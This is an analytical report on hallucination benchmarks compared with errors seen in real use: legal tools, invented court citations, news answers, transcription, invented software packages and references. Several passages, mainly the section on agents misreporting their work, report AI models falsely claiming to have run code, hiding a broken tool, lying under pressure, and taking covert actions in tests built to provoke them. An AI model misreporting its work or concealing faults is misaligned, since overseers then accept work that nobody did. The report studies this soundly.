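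OpenAI reports some other false statements under the heading of deception. One test measured how often models gave false reports about coding work, such as claiming to have done something they hadn't. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as Astra. In another test, the search tool was broken, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. A count of companies' hallucination tests would miss both if it relied on section headings.

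Anthropic still relies on short questions to measure factual errors, but it uses another company's benchmark. Claude Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, which means that right answers outnumbered wrong ones by 57 per hundred questions, so it got at most about 21% of the questions wrong. It abstained less than the older Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its accuracy was therefore higher than that of Mythos 5, but its net score was slightly lower, a difference within the margin of error. In November 2026 Anthropic replaced these models with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

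Anthropic also tests for "input hallucination", its term for misrepresenting a file, a tool's output or something the user said earlier. It uses other AI models to run Claude through about 4,100 simulated investigations and score its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models. The situations are artificial, but they include long, many-step work that short questions don't test. MASK, another test, checks whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than other recent Claude models, and sometimes followed instructions to write that the moon landing was faked. Its reasoning showed that it had the correct information, so this is closer to lying than to a gap in knowledge.

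For Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, Google DeepMind highlighted the FACTS suite and SimpleQA Verified, which are both Google's own work.

### What this means for the charge against academics

SimpleQA, PersonQA and AA-Omniscience all use questions with one checkable answer, and their makers didn't need a conference to accept them. This weakens the claim that academic careers are the main reason for such benchmarks. The cost of grading explains why the design is popular in both companies and academia. Even the two tests with long texts use programs for scoring.

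Companies share some of academics' incentives, which complicates the comparison. SimpleQA, FACTS and AA-Omniscience all came with papers, and the ACL Anthology includes Tamber and colleagues' work on the Vectara leaderboard. Companies also want other people to adopt their benchmarks, and a test that anyone can run in an afternoon spreads more easily. Short questions could therefore be popular with both companies and academics because both want attention. If so, the criticism would extend beyond academic publishing.

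The system cards give the charge more support. When OpenAI wanted to show that its product had improved, it chose errors that users had complained about. Academic benchmarks rarely use such errors. The obvious reason is that a university doesn't have millions of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI also saves money on labelling, because users who flag errors do part of it for free. Its choice therefore shows that a company finds production errors worth measuring, but not that academics would ignore them if they had the same data.

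Academics and companies also maintain their benchmarks differently. SimpleQA had a corrected version within a year, Google replaced the FACTS judges after about a year, and Vectara changed its articles after about two. TruthfulQA is still in use five years after its release despite documented faults. Publication rewards could explain this difference, because correcting an old benchmark rarely earns an academic a new paper. But these company tests are among the best known, while Solanke's much larger catalogue includes many forgotten ones. A company can also replace a test it runs itself more easily than academics can persuade hundreds of groups to switch.

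Outsiders see only the results that companies choose to publish. PersonQA doesn't appear in the hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card, but OpenAI may still run it. Companies may also have private tests built around their biggest customers' work, which would be the most relevant to this comparison. One way around this problem would be for a company to release flagged conversations, with the users' consent and the errors marked. If academics then tested their detectors on these conversations, access and cost were probably the main obstacles to using such data before. If most academics kept using short questions, incentives or habit would better explain that choice.

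## Which errors appear in real use, and whether benchmarks cover them

Judging whether hallucination benchmarks test the right errors requires knowing which errors occur when people use language models. Some studies of real products report a rate, such as the share of answers that contain an error. Other records only count incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A count shows that an error happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many people used the product without a problem or had a problem and didn't notice.

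### Legal research tools

Some of the best evidence comes from law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three retrieval-based tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. The companies had advertised retrieval as protection against hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free" linked citations.

Magesh and colleagues registered 202 questions before the test, so they couldn't pick questions the tools got wrong. They pasted each question into each tool and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or didn't back up its claims with proper citations. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers and is calculated from the other figures.

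| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had an error rate of 17%, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most of the questions. Its complete answers were wrong about as often as those from Westlaw's tool.

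Researchers chose the questions behind these rates instead of taking them from lawyers' actual queries. The tools were most accurate on the 22 questions with a deliberate false premise, so ordinary research questions alone would probably have produced worse results. The margin of error is about five or six percentage points. The results date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards.

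Most short-question benchmarks can't capture the errors that Magesh and colleagues found. In one answer, Westlaw's tool claimed that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Other answers cited a real case for the opposite of what the court had decided, an error a lawyer would notice only by reading the case. Only 30 of the study's 202 questions asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

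The study also shows why such work is rare. Grading the answers required legal training, and Magesh and colleagues call the process expensive and time-consuming. A fourth person who regraded 48 answers agreed with the original grade 85% of the time. Thomson Reuters also refused the team access to its Westlaw tool three times, and granted it only after the team had released its first results. Academics who want to test real products can therefore face obstacles unrelated to peer review.

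### Invented cases in court

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured a narrower error that is easier to check. They looked for citations to cases that don't exist and citations that pair one case's name with another's reference number. They asked eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, for the same 92 legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations.

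The share of false citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with an early version of GPT-4o in mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If each citation has a chance *r* of being false and the errors are independent, the chance that a document with ten citations contains at least one false one is

1 − (1 − r)¹⁰.

This gives 12% for the GPT-4o version and 49% for GPT-5.1. Real errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower the share affected. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a careful reader has more to check. OpenAI has since released several newer models, which these figures don't cover.

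The best-known record of such errors in actual filings, Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, is only a count of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, reports that the list had reached 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. American entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 for 2026.

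Between 2023 and 2024, the rate of false citations in free ChatGPT fell by about 95% while the number of entries more than tripled, so the growth in entries doesn't show that models got worse at the same pace. The count must depend heavily on other things, such as how many people draft filings with AI, how often judges and opponents check citations, and how many decisions reach Charlotin. If 1,000 filings in one year contain invented cases and courts notice 5% of them, the recorded total is 50. If only 800 do the next year but courts notice 20%, the total rises to 160 even though fewer filings contain invented cases.

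Even people who count the same thing get different totals. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three sources in early June. Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had attached warnings to 889 and 797. None of these totals can be turned into a useful rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) points out that the 719 cases recorded at the time could be called a tiny fraction of American litigation, but many filings involve no AI.

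The list probably misrepresents the mix of errors as well. An opponent can expose an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to discover that it was misdescribed. Courts will therefore catch a larger share of the invented cases than of the misread ones that Magesh and colleagues found in legal tools. The list is also a poor basis for comparing users or products. People without lawyers account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587, but these counts don't show who makes more mistakes per filing. Only about a fifth of the entries involving lawyers name the AI tool.

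### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports how often AI assistants' answers about news have significant problems, including problems other than hallucination. In a test by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters, including the BBC, journalists put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

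The study's 45% figure includes missing context and opinions presented as facts as well as hallucinations, though news stories could easily report it as the rate at which AI hallucinates. The closest figure to a factuality error rate is the 20% of answers with a significant accuracy problem. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of answers. These include claims that the cited source didn't support, which are faithfulness errors, but also answers that gave no source.

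Some features of the study may have raised these figures. The journalists told each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users do and which may have led to more sourcing problems. Broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they use the same document to ask for more control over how AI companies use their content. But Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers and every other assistant was below 25%, so the reviewers were evidently not just marking everything down. The BBC also found that the share of answers to its own questions with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

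The results for individual questions are the most useful for judging benchmarks. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Each question received about 90 answers, so chance can't explain a gap that large. At first this seems to support the critics, because the kind of question that is easiest to put in a benchmark had the fewest significant problems.

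The critics' point needs some refinement, because "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" also has a one-number answer, and 47% of the replies had a significant problem. The question was difficult because the death toll kept rising, and SimpleQA's rules for choosing questions exclude answers that change like this. Short questions could cover this kind of error if someone kept the reference answers up to date for as long as people used the benchmark.

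Other tests of news answers start from falsehoods that are already circulating. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims and fake content online. Several repeated misinformation, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

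Neither test gives an error rate for ordinary questions, because the testers deliberately asked about falsehoods. But both show that TruthfulQA had a sensible aim, because people do ask chatbots about popular falsehoods, even if the superstitions in TruthfulQA are less pressing than fake photographs now in circulation.

### Invented speech, software and references

Benchmark builders have given transcription much less attention. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to speak. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Inventions were more likely in recordings with long pauses. The 1% figure is for one set of recordings and a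 2023 system. Even a low rate could matter in a clinic, because a doctor who reads the transcript later cannot spot an invented sentence without the recording.

Spracklen and colleagues give another rate, for computer code, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). Programmers routinely download packages of ready-made software from public collections. The team had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code and checked whether the packages in them existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by openly available models didn't exist. An attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code. A programmer who looks up the name will then find the package and may install it.

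Hallucination researchers have a version of this problem in their own conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three major language conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. The researchers extracted about 740,000 references, tried to match those that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, an online archive of papers, and checked the unmatched ones by hand. They found 295 papers with at least one reference to a work that apparently doesn't exist. The number rose from 20 papers in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%), and the share at EMNLP 2025 was 3.7%.

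Sakai and colleagues checked only some of the references, so they call their total a lower bound. But the total counts papers with bad references, and AI may not have produced all of them. It includes references that resembled a real paper but got at least two important details wrong, a mistake people made long before chatbots. Some authors may also have copied a false reference from a database. Google Scholar had an entry for one paper that doesn't exist, and at least two real papers cited it. Still, human carelessness is unlikely to explain a ninefold rise in the rate in one year.

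Legal databases have also included invented cases. In 2023 a New York judge attached an invented case to a ruling that punished the lawyers who had cited it. According to UNC Law Library, both Westlaw and Lexis at first added the invented text to their collections, with links to the other invented cases it cited. A lawyer or a benchmark program that checks citations against a database can therefore accept an invented case as real.

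### When agents misreport their work

People who oversee agents depend on what the agents tell them, since few have time to read a record of every step. An agent could report running a test it never ran or finding something it didn't find. Such a report is a hallucination in the ordinary sense if the agent presents it as true. Calling it deliberate concealment requires some evidence that the model had the correct information and withheld or distorted it on purpose.

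We can show that an agent's report is false by comparing it with the record of what the agent did. In April 2025 the research group Transluce found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. It told one user that it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. The comparison shows that the reports were false, but not why the model made them. The model may have learned to write like a programmer, who would naturally mention running the code.

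In November 2025, Anthropic reported errors from real use in its account of a spying campaign that used Claude to break into computer systems. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work. An honest security team would have had the same problem as the hackers. Anthropic gave examples but didn't give an error rate.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that an automated monitor had found signs of deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses in conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, down from 4.8% for o3. OpenAI's category covers several kinds of dishonesty, so these figures are not the rate of false reports by agents. They also depend on how accurately the monitor classifies the models' reasoning.

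In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for concealment by putting them in situations designed to tempt them into covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% after special training. Because the situations were designed to provoke the behaviour, the 13% rate is weak evidence of how often o3 concealed things from its users.

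Some results could belong to either category. In the broken-search test from the GPT-6 Astra system card, a model that doesn't mention the fault may be hiding it or may have failed to detect it. Both mislead the user, but they need different remedies. A better record of tool errors would help with an oversight but might do little about a model that intends to deceive.

### Whether experts should come in earlier

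*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) argues that benchmarks miss important errors because their builders bring in experts too late. An expert who only reviews finished answers can't change which questions the benchmark includes or what counts as a good answer. The paper defines a hallucination as a statement, presented without qualification, that an expert judges to be incoherent, false or unverified.

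Sixty-four questions about elections and medicine illustrate the argument. A political consultant answered the election questions, a doctor answered the medical ones, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered all of them. A program then scored every answer on several measures meant to indicate hallucination. The doctor's answers scored as considerably more likely to be hallucinated than the model's answers to the same questions.

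One reason was that the doctor cited no sources. When the researchers asked what he would cite if he had to, he answered "med school". He also mentioned several possible diagnoses, as doctors do before they have test results, and the program counted this as speculation. The scores measured writing style and had little to do with whether the answers were right.

This is a striking failure of construct validity, but it is weaker evidence about when experts should join. The consultant helped write the election questions, while the researchers wrote the medical ones without the doctor. The scores favoured the consultant over the model on elections, which fits the argument for involving experts early. However, there was only one expert in each field, and election rules have clearer answers than diagnoses. Several of the scores were also designed to detect fiction and came out as zero for every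 answer, so better scores might have solved the problem without involving the doctor earlier.

Norman and colleagues accept that experts can cost several hundred dollars an hour, but argue that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that many teams can share the experts' work and reuse it for later models. The comparison with training costs is fair for a large company but not much help to a university group that doesn't train models. Reuse also works better for questions than for labels, and some reference answers become outdated. The legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested still described an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022.

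### How well benchmarks match these errors

The table compares the errors described so far with the closest benchmarks. SimpleQA is in the last row for comparison.

| Error | Length of output | Source material | Typical user | Possible cost | Can anyone check it? | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented court cases | Several pages | Often none | Lawyers and people without one | Fines, delays, lost cases | Yes, with a case database | LePhantomCite |
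| Misread court decisions | A few hundred words | Case law | Lawyers | Wrong legal advice | Yes, by reading the case | Legal benchmarks, in part |
| Wrong news answers | A few paragraphs | Changing web pages | General public | Misinformed readers | Usually, but the answer may change | FACTS search test, in part |
| Invented speech | A phrase or sentence | Audio | Doctors and others who read transcripts | A false record | Only with the recording | None of the twelve compared earlier |
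| Invented software packages | One name | Usually none | Programmers | Malicious software | Yes, until an attacker registers the name | Tests like Spracklen's |
| Invented references | One reference | Published research | Researchers | Wasted time, false support for a claim | Yes, unless a database has copied it | LePhantomCite, for law only |
| False reports by agents | A summary of many steps | The agent's own records | Anyone who delegates work | Acceptance of work that nobody did | Only with complete records | AgentHallu, in part |
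| Wrong answers in SimpleQA | A few words | None | None | None | Yes, with the answer key | SimpleQA |

SimpleQA differs from most of these errors in almost every column, but academic benchmarks do cover some of them. Liu and colleagues at Princeton based LePhantomCite, their benchmark for checking legal citations, on errors described in real court filings. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) presents another legal benchmark, with 3,396 claims about court decisions. Half of the claims are refuted by the decision, a quarter are supported, and the rest can't be found in it. There are also medical benchmarks, such as MedHallu, and *OpenHalDet* includes tests of code and tool use.

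These benchmarks cover the right subjects but still rely heavily on planted errors. *When Citations Mislead?* added uncited precedents and plausible missing details to claims. Liu and colleagues altered citations in 500 excerpts from real legal briefs, all filed before 2022 so that AI was unlikely to have written any of them. For example, they created misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms. They knew where the errors were, but a model's own mistakes may be harder or easier to find. For misrepresented decisions, which are difficult to fake convincingly, they added 300 statements written by language models and checked each one by hand.

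LePhantomCite also tests agents, which can search legal databases over many steps before they decide. The best one, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors, taking an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. It was reliable on cases that don't exist but found only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Its F1 was 55.0%. If that score and the 84.4% recall cover the same citations, its precision was only about 41%, so about three in five of its warnings counted as false alarms, a rate that a busy court would struggle to handle. A few of those warnings did identify real mistakes by the lawyers.

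AgentHallu covers agents that do other kinds of work. The best model found the first wrong step in only 41.1% of runs overall, and in 11.6% for tool-use errors. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to use one model to supervise another. However, AgentHallu tests whether a model can find the cause of an error in a complete record. An overseer usually has to decide earlier, from a short, confidently worded summary, whether the record is worth opening.

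I think the gap between real errors and benchmark coverage is closing fastest for legal citations, where errors are embarrassing, public and fairly easy to verify. The gap is wider for misread sources, because someone with training has to read both the answer and the source, and for news, because the right answer changes. It is widest for false reports by agents. Most of the evidence comes from companies and evaluators with access to internal records, and a university can't easily collect examples from real users.

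The people who studied errors in use were often outside machine learning. Broadcasters ran the news study, a lawyer keeps the database of court cases, and the study of legal tools appeared in a law journal. Full Fact has also started its own benchmark, which *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* introduces. This pattern could mean that machine learning conferences don't reward such work, but these groups also had resources that most machine learning researchers lack, such as journalists who could judge news answers and lawyers who could read the cases.

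Benchmark builders can still use incident records to learn what kinds of error exist, but not how common each kind is. Liu and colleagues, for example, took their five types of false citation from court decisions. A benchmark that copied the proportions in Charlotin's database would probably contain too many invented cases and too few real cases cited for something they don't say.
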